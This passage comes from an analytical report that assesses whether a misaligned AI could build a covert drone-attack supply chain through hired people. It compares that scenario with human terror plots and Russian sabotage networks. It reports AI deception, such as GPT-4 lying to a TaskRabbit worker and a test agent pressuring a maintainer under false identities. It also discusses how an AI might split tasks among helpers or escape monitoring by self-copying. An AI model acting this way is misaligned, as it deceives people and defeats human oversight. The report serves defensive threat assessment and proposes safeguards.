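Later reports made the preparations sound more advanced. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot* (2026), said the indictment describes members who "began amassing" explosives, drones, guns and other equipment. The Justice Department's summary, *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*, says they conspired to provide such things, which does not mean they already had them. According to Michigan Public's *Authorities arrest 2 more suspects in planned attack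 on Trump's UFC show* (2026), the earlier charging documents suggested that the group was still looking for armed drones. The FBI director's statement that his agency had stopped drones armed with explosives therefore goes further than the published evidence.

The group did have some of what a drone attack requires. Prosecutors say William Falkner, a 21-year-old from Washington state, had experience making and flying drones. Alvarez allegedly gave Jordan Rincker, in Missouri, a 3D printer for making drones and $1,200 in cash to share among the others. Rincker allegedly sent $100 of it through a payment app to Bryan Roa in California, for petrol to collect the "drone operator". Rincker told an investigator that he did not intend to build drones and wanted the printer for crafts.

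#### How close the attack was

The defendants were much closer to carrying out a shooting than a drone attack. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) called the drones the least developed part of the plan and noted that the guns were real. One defendant wanted five teams of three, each with a sniper, a lookout and a drone operator. That would have taken 15 people, nearly twice the number charged with the conspiracy.

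The planning also continued after Proper's arrest. Proper was supposed to drive Chandler Scaggs, an alleged sniper, from West Virginia to Washington. When Scaggs lost contact with Proper, Scaggs allegedly arranged another ride. Roa set out from California but turned back when his vehicle broke down. He says he was going to a protest. The US attorney in charge of the case thought it "pretty likely" that somebody would have driven to Washington to do something, but said nobody will ever know what would have happened.

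A grand jury indicted all eight men on 9 July for conspiring to support terrorists and conspiring to commit murder. The first charge carries up to 15 years in prison and the second up to life. Scaggs's lawyer said there was a "significant disconnect" between the seriousness of the charges and his client's naivety, according to Salina Post's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026). The judge set the trial for 14 September, but it is unclear whether it began then. NDTV reports that prosecutors have charged two more men in related cases, one with obstructing justice and the other with possessing weapons and destroying records. It also reports that everyone accused has pleaded not guilty.

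### The arrest in Kuwait

On 12 August 2026 Kuwait's interior ministry announced the arrest of a Kuwaiti citizen whom it linked to Islamic State. The ministry said he had trained in making explosives and drones, and had built a drone to attack a "vital facility", according to Gulf News' *Kuwait foils terrorist plot targeting vital facility*. It credited surveillance by its security services. It did not name the suspect or the target, or report finding any explosives.

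The case belongs in the record because the ministry specifically described a drone, but it deserves less weight than the others because the only account is a short official statement that no court has publicly tested. Kuwait was also not clearly at peace. Iranian missiles and drones had already struck it, so its security services had more reason than most to watch for people interested in drones.

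### Who raised the alarm

The first known lead came from a family member in one of the seven cases, from informants in two and from state surveillance in one. It is unclear how the other three investigations began. None of the four known leads came from a check on a drone purchase or from a border search. Online messages helped investigators identify other suspects in the White House case and gave prosecutors evidence against Al Bared, but they are not known to have started either investigation.

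Three of the four known leads therefore came from people the plotter lived with or confided in. The informants in the Ferdaus and Philippi cases were working with the FBI, so Proper's mother is the only person known to have raised the alarm on her own initiative. One such case in seven is too few for a reliable rate, but it fits the argument that plots can be detected through people, because relatives and confidants see changes in behaviour that shop staff cannot. If the plotter were a misaligned AI, they would have to notice those changes in its intermediaries.

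Families do not always report what they see. Roa's relatives noticed he had become irritable and anxious and was spending a lot of time shooting. When he disappeared on 10 June, they considered calling the police but decided not to. Relatives may fear that a call will send a son to prison over something he never meant to do. Police could make it easier to call by offering families a confidential advice line and explaining that a first response may involve medical help.

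Proper's gun purchases did matter, because they worried his mother. Each sale might have looked normal to a dealer, who could not see that he had just left his job and was talking about missions against the government. The group's drone purchases would have been no easier to notice, since the $1,300 it hoped to collect is less than many hobbyists spend.

The seven cases still do not show that purchase checks fail. In the two FBI operations, agents were already watching during the important transactions, so an alert from a seller would have added little. If a shop's report led to the arrests in Belgium or Britain, police may have kept it secret. Checks can also deter people before there is a plot to discover. The cases give no evidence that purchase checks are a common first lead for small plots. But the cases are a poor test of checks on bulk chemical purchases or repeated orders, because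 these plotters are not known to have made either.

### The plots that are missing from the record

The seven cases include only plots that someone discovered. They leave out people who prepared an attack and were never noticed, people who quietly gave up, and people whom police stopped on an unrelated charge. Nobody knows how many such people there were, so we can't tell whether the authorities detect most drone plots or only a small share.

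One American incident suggests that counts of drone plots miss some attempts. In July 2020 someone flew a modified drone towards an electricity substation in Pennsylvania, and it crashed on a nearby roof. US agencies later judged that the operator had probably meant to disrupt the power supply. The drone carried no explosive, and the agencies had not identified the operator when they circulated their assessment in 2021. If the drone had flown away, the attempt might never have been counted.

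Successful attacks are much harder to overlook than plots, so their number puts a rough limit on how many capable plotters escape notice. Such attacks have happened outside war zones, as in August 2018, when drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president was speaking. But they are rare in countries without an armed conflict or powerful criminal groups, so probably few people there have had a working armed drone, wanted to use it and gone undetected. The rarity of attacks is much weaker evidence about how many people own a drone and are still looking for explosives, because they are not yet able to attack.

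Plotters who look for accomplices online, ask strangers for explosives or live with attentive parents are also more likely to be caught than skilled people who work alone and say little. The recorded plotters are therefore probably more talkative than plotters in general, and conclusions about how people give themselves away apply best to similar plotters. Police can partly correct for this by studying attackers who succeeded, to see what sellers, neighbours and relatives noticed but did not report.

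Early arrests also make plots look amateurish. The Belgian suspects' bomb did not work, but they might have repaired it in another month. Undercover operations, by contrast, can make plots look nearly complete. A fair comparison between cases has to separate what the suspects obtained themselves from what the government gave them, and allow for the time they would have had without intervention.

Officials' first statements also distort the picture, because an agency that has just stopped a plot has reason to stress how serious it was. In the White House case, the early claims of 23 participants and armed drones were more dramatic than the account in the sworn documents. Trial evidence is more reliable because defence lawyers can challenge it, but it often appears a year or more after the arrests.

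Better records would reduce some of this uncertainty. Police could log every credible report of a planned drone attack, including false alarms, along with who made it and what they had noticed. Analysts could then estimate how many false alarms come from families, sellers and online platforms for every real plot each source reports. The log would still miss preparations that nobody noticed, but it would be a much better guide to where to spend money than a short list of prosecutions.

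## What AI agents have done through people, 2023 to 2026

Police learned of several drone plots from people close to the plotters. A misaligned AI would need people for every physical step, so it matters how well AI systems can hire, instruct and persuade them. No public record describes an AI agent arranging a violent act through hired people. The evidence is of AI agents taking smaller steps, such as ordering stock, advertising a job or persuading a stranger to donate.

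### The worker GPT-4 deceived in 2023

The best-known early case comes from the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether an early version of the model could act on its own. In one test, the model needed someone to solve the kind of picture puzzle websites use to tell people from software. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

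The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its steps on the site and gave it hints. In the same tests, it was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without assistance. The exchange is good evidence that a model of that generation could write a plausible lie to a worker, but weak evidence that it could have found and managed a worker without help.

### Shops and a café run by AI agents

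In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, filled the shelves. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the model. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. The model sold goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told them to pay into an account that did not exist. At one point it also claimed it would deliver orders in person.

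The experiment's design made it unusually easy to get the physical work done, because the people who carried the boxes wanted the experiment to run and the seller also helped run it. Later shops, including the kiosk that ordered a live fish, have dealt more with people outside the experiment.

Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes how an AI called Mona handles the café's work, from applying for Swedish permits to stocking coffee beans. Mona also hires staff and finds suppliers, and has mixed up orders, according to Distill Intelligence's news roundup *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, citing the San Francisco news site SFGATE, reported that the shop, the café and a radio station run by AI were all losing money.

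The café's losses make it doubtful that an AI with a small budget could rely on a shop to increase it. They don't prove that the agent is a bad manager, since new cafés often lose money. The staff and suppliers also know that a real company is behind the business and can sign a lease and be held responsible for unpaid bills. An AI acting in secret would have to do without such a company or find people to take its place.

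### Websites where agents hire people

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for online and physical jobs. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. Requesters can post jobs on the website or through software interfaces, including one that lets AI agents post directly.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 public listings collected from the site on 20 February. Requesters had posted 99 of them through the software connections. The median pay was $25 per worker. Only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular place.

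A listing posted by software may not come from an AI acting on its own, because a person can write the listing and use a program to post it. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system asked workers to call an organisation and report the answers to an address that only a program would read. These patterns are strong evidence of automation but give little indication of who chose the goal.

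Two listings came closer to what a covert buyer would want. An account called "Clawdia" offered to pay someone to deliver a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account, writing as an AI that needed a body, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, and 31 people applied. The researchers think the second listing is consistent with an AI having written it unaided, though a person could have posted it as a joke. They do not report that anyone made the delivery or designed the shell.

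Very few of the advertised places were filled. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker, because requesters could close a job without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a trivial job, did the task and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Many people were willing to apply for work from an unknown requester in the site's first weeks, but these results do not establish that agents could get much work done.

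By the end of May, few listings were openly attributed to agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 paid tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman. The site labelled the requester as human in 676 cases and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 account names. These figures don't show that agents were using the site less than in February. The two studies measured different things, and the label may have been as unreliable in May as it was in February, when the site labelled all 99 software-posted listings "human".

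YeckehZaare mainly studied the proof that requesters demanded. Almost half the tasks involved physical action, 37 per cent required a photograph and 31 per cent required proof of identity. Listings labelled as coming from agents were more likely to require physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75 per cent, against 55 per cent of those labelled as coming from humans). YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis because he chose the comparison after seeing the data. The difference would make sense, because a requester that can't visit a place has to ask for evidence that the worker did. That evidence could also help investigators if the site keeps it.

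Like Mehta and Deshkumar's data, the study covers advertisements, not finished work, and more than half of the 779 tasks had already been cancelled. In August, one rival site had no open jobs and another had four.

### Persuading strangers in debate and for charity

An agent that hires people also has to keep them willing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with someone arguing for it, and rated it again.

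The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. When 43 of the debaters returned after two sessions of coaching against the AI, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

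The gap disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. They conclude that its advantage came from the amount of information it could deliver. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

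The experiments are well designed, and the donation result is more useful here because people acted as well as changing their minds. But the most anyone could lose was a pound they had just been given. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An intermediary who has to buy something this week and post it next month would need to stay persuaded long after a ten-minute chat had ended.

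All the conversations were between strangers, so the experiments are fairly similar to an AI contacting workers online. They are a poor guide to whether an AI could replace people like the relatives and employees who placed Sujan's orders.

### What recruiting someone for a crime adds

A person who takes an odd job online has to believe the work is real and the pay will arrive. Someone asked to commit a crime also has to accept the risk of prison and trust that the stranger is not a swindler or an undercover officer. That person can refuse, keep an advance payment and do nothing, or go to the police.

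*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through people they hire online. An agent that can pay for labour can have a worker drive, move objects and meet others face to face. The article does not describe any crime that an agent had arranged. Its examples of jobs then on RentAHuman were harmless, such as reviewing a restaurant or surveying the quality of a school in Haiti.

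The argument is most convincing for people who don't know what they are helping with, like the lorry drivers who carried Ukraine's drones across Russia. It is much less convincing for work on munitions, because the purpose of that work is hard to hide.

The advertisements on RentAHuman are weak evidence that some people would agree to dishonest work. Mehta and Deshkumar found offers for people to open accounts in bulk and to pose as someone else in job interviews, and one related advertisement drew 72 applications. Applying is free, and nobody knows how many applicants understood the job or would have gone through with it. The clearest offenders seem to have been people using the site for fraud. Simple text-screening rules would have flagged 51 listings that the researchers considered abusive and one that they did not, but the researchers wrote the rules after reading the same listings.

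AI's skill at persuasion may also carry over poorly to recruiting people for crimes. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments won by supplying more information, whereas a recruiter for a crime has reason to reveal as little as possible. The recruit can also show every message to the police. Kempkey and colleagues see a realistic possibility that AI could help armed groups coordinate with one another, but of their judgements about terrorism, they are least confident in this one, because there is no precedent for AI enabling such cooperation where it was not possible before.

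The closest observed case of an agent putting improper pressure on a person comes from a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that a test agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. The case shows that an agent may try such pressure and that a person can refuse, but one refusal can't establish how often the pressure would fail.

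### The software that made a cheap drone follow someone

In 2026 Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether publicly available AI models could write software that lets a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* is the primary account, although Andon Labs designed the benchmark, Drone-Bench, and ran it without giving Anthropic access. The trade publication OODA Loop put the drone's price at $100 in *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*.

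Andon Labs divided the job into five parts: mapping the office, locating the drone, moving between rooms, recognising the person and following them. It ran each part many times in simulation. To pass, a model's code had to do at least as well as code Andon Labs' staff had written with the help of coding agents. The staff were AI specialists but not full-time roboticists, so the standard reflects a reasonable effort by competent people, not the best that experts could achieve.

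Of 15 models from three developers, the newer ones generally got further. In its best result from ten attempts, the top model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's code on every part except mapping, where it reached about 47 per cent of the standard. On average it passed three of the five parts. On the real drone it followed a person more closely than the staff's code did, but errors in its map spoiled the navigation, and it flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. It never completed the whole task by itself. The successful full run that Anthropic shows used the code written by people and AI together.

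Newer models have scored higher, with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both above 90 per cent according to World Journal, which described them as almost as good as the human-written code. The improvement may be smaller than it sounds, because if the score is a plain average of the five parts, a model with full marks on four and 47 per cent on mapping would already score about 89 per cent. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether a model can now fly the complete route unaided.

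The models wrote the programs in advance and did not steer the drone. Andon Labs explained in a discussion of *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, its post announcing the benchmark, that the drone was too slow to follow anyone when a model chose each movement, and that models were "really bad" at choosing them.

None of the evaluation's five parts involved a weapon. A demonstration video ended with the drone firing a small mock munition, but this was not a scored task, and people had supplied the drone, the munition and the office. Anthropic also notes that the drone moved slowly through one floor plan with few people in it, and that Andon Labs did not test it outdoors or in a crowd. The evaluation is good evidence that AI is reducing the programming skill needed to make a drone follow someone. It provides no evidence on whether an AI could obtain explosives, find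 somebody to arm the drone or get it to a target.

### Guiding people through manual work

Language models are best at the software part of the job, so judging their advice on physical work requires separate evidence. The strongest evidence comes from a biology trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with AI models or with ordinary internet access alone.

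The AI group did no better on the trial's main measure, which was completing the core series of tasks. About 5 per cent of the AI group (roughly four people) completed them, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the other group (roughly five). With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

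The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Laboratory work also differs from building or repairing an aircraft. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent technicians, but only weak evidence about how much newer models would help beginners in a workshop.

A less formal attempt is consistent with this result. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) is a reporter's account of his own attempt, which he began with no relevant skills. He had months of guidance from chatbots and help from people he hired, but his prototype crashed and he ended up without a working weapon. This is one man's experience, with no comparison group. Someone with an engineering background, such as Al Bared in Coventry, would probably have got further.

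### Which steps have been shown

The table separates what AI systems have done in ordinary use from what they have done only in tests. "Ordinary use" includes the experimental shops, because they dealt with real goods and customers.

| Step | Where it has been shown | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices and writing to suppliers | Ordinary use | People usually set the aim |
| Ordering everyday goods | Ordinary use | A known company stood behind the agent, and mistakes were common |
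| Advertising physical jobs to strangers | Ordinary use | Often unclear whether a person chose the job |
| Hiring staff for a café | Reported in ordinary use | Thin sourcing, and a company behind the agent |
| Getting an anonymous worker to finish a physical job without human help | Not reliably documented | The studies cover advertisements, not completed work |
| Persuading strangers to give away small sums | Tests only | At most £1 at stake, with no lasting effect found |
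| Writing software for a drone to follow a person | Tests only | Anthropic's report records no complete run by a model alone |
| Making novices better at skilled manual work | Not shown | The one large trial used mid-2025 models |
| Recruiting someone who knows the job is a serious crime | Not shown | Success in secret might not become public |
| Obtaining an armed drone for the AI's own purposes | Not shown | The same |

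Different systems have also demonstrated the steps separately, with different kinds of help. The agent in Stockholm had a company's support, and the AI that raised money for charity didn't have to choose whom to approach. In the drone test, a mistake in the first part ruined two later ones, though the model did well on those when Andon Labs tested them alone. Buying and hiring could fail in the same way, for example if an agent sends a competent worker to collect the wrong item.

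The lack of a recorded case is only moderately reassuring, since RentAHuman had been open for eight months by October 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse there, none involving weapons, but a careful buyer would be least likely to ask for a weapon on a public website.

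## Where the comparison with an AI holds and where it fails

A misaligned AI would need the same seven things as the armed groups. The AI in this comparison has modest means, with a payment account and a network connection but no state backing.

| Need | What the armed groups had | What such an AI would have | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxes, drug income or a sponsor | Whatever it could earn or an employer had entrusted to it | The groups, though a few drones cost little |
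| Buyers | Relatives, employees, traders, sympathisers | Strangers hired online | The groups |
| Airframes | Ordinary shops and distributors | The same shops, through a buyer | About equal |
| Munitions | Battlefields, a sponsor, stolen mining explosives, experts | Nothing, unless an accomplice supplied them | The groups, by a wide margin |
| A place to work | Workshops that police could not or did not enter | A helper's home or a rented room | The groups |
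| Trained operators | Members who could practise for months | Software for part of the flying, a hired pilot | The groups, by a shrinking margin |
| Time | Years, at the risk of air strikes or raids | Patience, but no guarantee of staying in operation | Unclear |

The comparison holds best for buying airframes. A shop assistant sees only the person at the counter, so a buyer working for an AI would look the same as one working for Islamic State.

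The comparison fails most clearly for munitions. An AI would have none of the groups' sources and would have to find one by asking people, some of whom would be police officers or would report the request to the police.

Money matters more for paying helpers than for buying drones, because people want to be paid for taking serious risks. The shops and the café that AI agents have run so far lost money. An agent might instead misuse an employer's budget that it handles, so spending limits and human approval of new payees are useful controls.

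Having no premises is a smaller problem for an AI than being unable to see what happens inside them. Islamic State had inspectors who approved finished weapons. An AI would depend on what its helpers told it, and a helper can exaggerate, send an old photograph or fail to notice a fault. Organisers working from abroad have the same difficulty. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a study by ICCT, a counterterrorism institute in The Hague, reports that a network run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, attempted two arson attacks in Lithuania in September 2024 and sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. Using a second person to check the work makes reports more reliable but also adds a witness.

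Whether an AI could sustain a long plan is harder to judge. Software doesn't get bored or lose its nerve, even over two years. But developers retire and replace models, and service providers close accounts that break their rules. A plan as long as Ukraine's preparations in Russia would have to survive both.

### How much hands-on skill the campaigns needed

Some weapons required much more skill than others. People can learn to fly a quadcopter quickly. Islamic State took about two years to progress from surveillance to regular bombing, but some of that delay may reflect other priorities rather than difficulty. Long-range aircraft required far more skill, and the Houthis, unlike Islamic State, had foreign teachers. Making reliable munitions was also hard, as the Mexican cartels' many duds show.

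Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread from conflict zones so far. They also expect capable AI agents to increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. The two judgements are compatible, because good advice can persuade someone to start a project that he still lacks the skill to finish.

An AI would know more engineering theory than any of the groups' technicians, but it would rely on the person doing the work to describe what is wrong, and a novice often doesn't know which details matter. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices. An AI may rely less on such descriptions as models get better at interpreting pictures and sound.

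Lack of skill is therefore a weak barrier to flying a quadcopter but a strong one to arming it or building a larger drone. An AI could try to hire someone with the skill, but an explosives expert would be the hardest helper to deceive.

### What an AI could do better

An AI could write to suppliers in almost any language, answer technical questions and handle many conversations at once. Islamic State's buyers had to handle their correspondence by hand. Conflict Armament Research found that, besides the false directors of Advance Technology Global, the buyers invented several employees who discussed technical and business matters with suppliers by email and online chat. A language model could easily keep such characters consistent, which takes a person some effort.

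Fluent letters are therefore weaker evidence of an honest customer than they used to be. Sellers can check that the named person exists and that the firm trades in such goods. Conflict Armament Research also found that some websites for hiring contractors did not verify buyers or sellers and did not necessarily vet the jobs, even those with military applications. Verifying clients and reviewing sensitive jobs before posting them would fix most of this problem.

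Good correspondence would solve only part of the problem. The suppliers who grew suspicious of the camera-tracking project were probably reacting to the work requested as well as the letters. Running more conversations at once would also create more records and involve more people who might talk to each other.

An AI has no relatives to notice a change in it, although its helpers do. The nearest equivalent is monitoring the records that a developer or service provider may keep of what the AI writes. This works only if somebody reviews the records and can recognise a worrying pattern, which Anthropic found difficult when the individual requests looked mundane. It fails if the AI has copied itself to a computer that nobody supervises, so the other safeguards depend on preventing that.

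### The risk in every helper

A helper who knows the purpose can go to the police, demand more money or keep what he has already received. The armed groups had ways to reduce these risks. Sujan employed relatives, the Houthis drew on tribal ties, and cartels can threaten people who talk. An AI could offer money, but not kinship or protection, and a stranger would have little reason to fear it or be loyal to it.

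A helper who doesn't know what the work is for has less to report but may work it out. The suppliers who left the camera-tracking project are the clearest example, though the public record does not establish that any of them told the police. A contractor who feels uneasy about a client may think he has nothing definite to say. An official contact point that accepts vague suspicions, and promises not to treat the caller as a suspect, would make such reports more likely.

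The more helpers a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will alert someone. Suppose each helper has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With *n* helpers, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 23 per cent for five helpers and 64 per cent for 20. The 5 per cent is illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate, which would differ from job to job. Helpers who know one another also do not decide independently.

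An organiser can give each person a smaller part of the work, which makes any one helper less likely to understand its purpose but requires more helpers and more deliveries between them. This works badly for munitions, because whoever handles one is likely to recognise it. Divided work is hard to investigate because each report looks trivial alone, so shops, haulage firms and online platforms need to send their reports to a place where someone can connect them.

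### Saboteurs recruited online in Europe

The armed groups mostly relied on people they had some connection with. A sabotage campaign in Europe is a closer parallel to a hostile AI, because its organisers recruit many of the saboteurs online, pay them and never meet them. European governments attribute the campaign to Russian intelligence services.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Western officials told the Financial Times that the expulsions led to the rise of "disposable" agents, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026). Russian attacks in Europe quadrupled between 2022 and 2023 and nearly tripled the following year, according to CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*. Growth has since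 slowed, but attacks have become more violent. UA.News' *Attacks on Starlink and the Involvement of Criminal Elements* cites International Institute for Strategic Studies figures showing that incidents rose by 16 per cent over a year to 2026, while arson and the use of explosive devices doubled.

ICCT counted 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identified 172 perpetrators. About 95 per cent of them had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Money motivated nearly all of them, including most of those who sympathised with Russia. Recruiters often began with a small, simple task and later offered more money for more serious ones. Some recruits, particularly the young, did not know who the client was.

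One Estonian case followed this pattern. In January 2025 a Moldovan man set fire to a grocery shop as a test and was then told to burn a restaurant in Tallinn called Slava Ukraina ("Glory to Ukraine"). He brought in a cousin who did not know of the link to Russian intelligence. Both left the country, but police caught them in Italy. An Estonian court sentenced the man to six and a half years and the cousin to two and a half, most of it suspended, according to Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus*.

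Reporters have also seen the recruitment for themselves. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, they showed a chat with a Telegram account to officials from five security agencies, and four said it closely resembled real cases of Russian recruitment. Nobody has linked that account to a particular attack. A German security source called agents recruited this way "cheap, fast and safe".

These cases are good evidence that a distant organiser can pay strangers to commit crimes, including some who know they are committing one. They support the idea that an AI could do the same more strongly than the evidence from job websites does. They are weaker evidence that anonymous messages are enough, because many recruits were not really strangers. ICCT found that friends played a crucial role in recruiting young people. People from occupied parts of Ukraine often heard from someone they had known before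 the war. About 90 per cent of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person.

The parcel bomb plot of July 2024 relied partly on such a tie. VSquare's *Crossing NATO Lines* reports that one courier agreed to deliver a package because his former commander asked. The saboteurs divided the contents into four shipments, three of which caught fire at airports and in warehouses in Poland, Germany and the United Kingdom. Other participants had apparently answered offers of money for seemingly harmless tasks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's GRU Behind Airport Parcel Bombing Plot, European Intelligence Believes* (2025). An AI could make such offers, but it has no former comrades to ask for help.

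### How often the saboteurs failed or were caught

According to Daly's *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, an earlier version of the ICCT count, which ran to July 2025, listed 110 attacks. Saboteurs carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled the other 21, or 19 per cent. This is the best available failure rate, but it is a poor measure of how well the attacks worked, because an attack can go ahead and achieve nothing. The second pair of arsonists in Lithuania, for example, failed to set their target alight.

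The true share of plots that were foiled could be higher or lower than the recorded share. Police may keep a foiled plot secret to protect a source, while a successful arson may pass for an accident. The next version of the count added 29 incidents from before the summer of 2025 that researchers had missed, so the first version included at most four-fifths of the cases from its own period.

No reliable arrest rate exists, because the 172 perpetrators include only people whom investigators identified, and the number who escaped notice is unknown. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible, whereas ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Some of the 320 were probably ordinary crimes or accidents, but if even a modest share were sabotage, many saboteurs have not been caught.

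Serious attacks seem to lead to more arrests, though sometimes long afterwards. Lithuania has charged 15 suspects over the parcel bombs and five defendants are on trial in Poland, according to The Insider's *Drone with detonator found near Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport* (2026). Investigators also traced the attacks to their sponsor. *Russia's low-level agents*, an academic study of 145 people, found that the networks were hierarchical and members knew only part of the operation, apparently so that Russia could deny involvement, but careless security by intelligence officers undermined those denials.

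### What the Russian state still supplied

Recruiting saboteurs online still required a state. The recruiters included former members of the Wagner mercenary organisation, who had signed up fighters in poor Russian regions and were used to judging who might accept. A Cuban-born dance teacher in Russia recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024, according to *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. An AI might send as many messages as such a recruiter, but it is less clear that it could judge people as well.

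According to ICCT, 11 Serbian recruits arrested in 2025 had reportedly been trained for their missions by another Serbian. Russia and Belarus also gave refuge to organisers and some attackers. The men who blew up a railway line in Poland in November 2025 entered the country for the attack and then returned to Belarus.

For the more dangerous attacks, the state supplied the explosives. UNN's *Prepared sabotage on the railway near Kharkiv* reports that Russian handlers noticed a mechanic near Kharkiv through his Telegram comments and used drones to deliver bomb components to him. Ukraine's security service caught him, and a court sentenced him to 15 years. The account comes from the service that made the arrest, but if it is accurate, even a recruit willing to attack a railway depended on his handlers for the part that is hardest to buy.

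Two of the plots involved armed drones, and neither succeeded. In 2024 the GRU planned to use drones against targets in Poland, Germany and Lithuania, with explosives hidden in food cans. Polish counterintelligence detained an alleged courier who had carried the cans and drone parts, according to Polskie Radio's *Russia ‘plotted sabotage in Poland, Lithuania and Germany using drones’* (2025). ICCT reports that the possible targets included football matches at Euro 2024, but the Polish minister responsible for the intelligence services named critical infrastructure instead, so the targets are less certain than the plot itself.

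In early August 2026, staff at Leipzig/Halle airport found a drone carrying a bomb near a Ukrainian cargo aircraft loaded with ammunition. A German minister said damage to the detonator had prevented an explosion, according to The Irish Times' *Leipzig drone bomb was found near Ukrainian plane carrying ammunition* (2026). UA.News later wrote that police had intercepted several drones, but reports from the time describe a single drone that reached the airfield and failed to explode.

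The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026) reported that within a month, investigators believed they had identified two likely perpetrators. Zoria's *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal* (2026) described one suspect as an intelligence operative and the other as a petty criminal. One handled preparation and logistics, and the other left a scrap of glove on the equipment used to fly the drone. These are press accounts of an unfinished investigation, and Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) reported only that clues "apparently" pointed to Russian intelligence.

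If the accounts are right, a hired outsider did only part of the work at Leipzig. For an attack that needed a drone and a working bomb, the organisers apparently sent one of their own people, and the bomb still failed. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are more relevant to a covert drone attack than the many arsons.

Russia can also bear losses that might end an AI's plan. If police arrest a courier, his handlers are safe in Russia and can recruit another. Exposure embarrasses the government but doesn't remove it, so Russia can tolerate a campaign in which the authorities foil one plot in five. A misaligned AI that depended on secrecy might not survive the first arrest, because messages on a recruit's phone could lead investigators to its accounts and then to its developer, who could shut it down.

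### Whether a capable AI would choose another route

An AI able to build a secret supply line through dozens of people might not need one. It could instead cause harm through computer networks, without physical work, or seek influence over people who already command armed forces. On this view, studying drone purchases prepares governments for a method that the most dangerous systems would not use.

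Kempkey and colleagues describe one such alternative. A state weakened by a long conflict may use AI systems to replace people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system in one of those roles would have information and power through the role itself, without having to buy anything. They treat this as the most speculative part of their analysis, and add that the danger could shrink, or even reverse, if the AI supports human decision-makers under effective oversight instead of replacing them.

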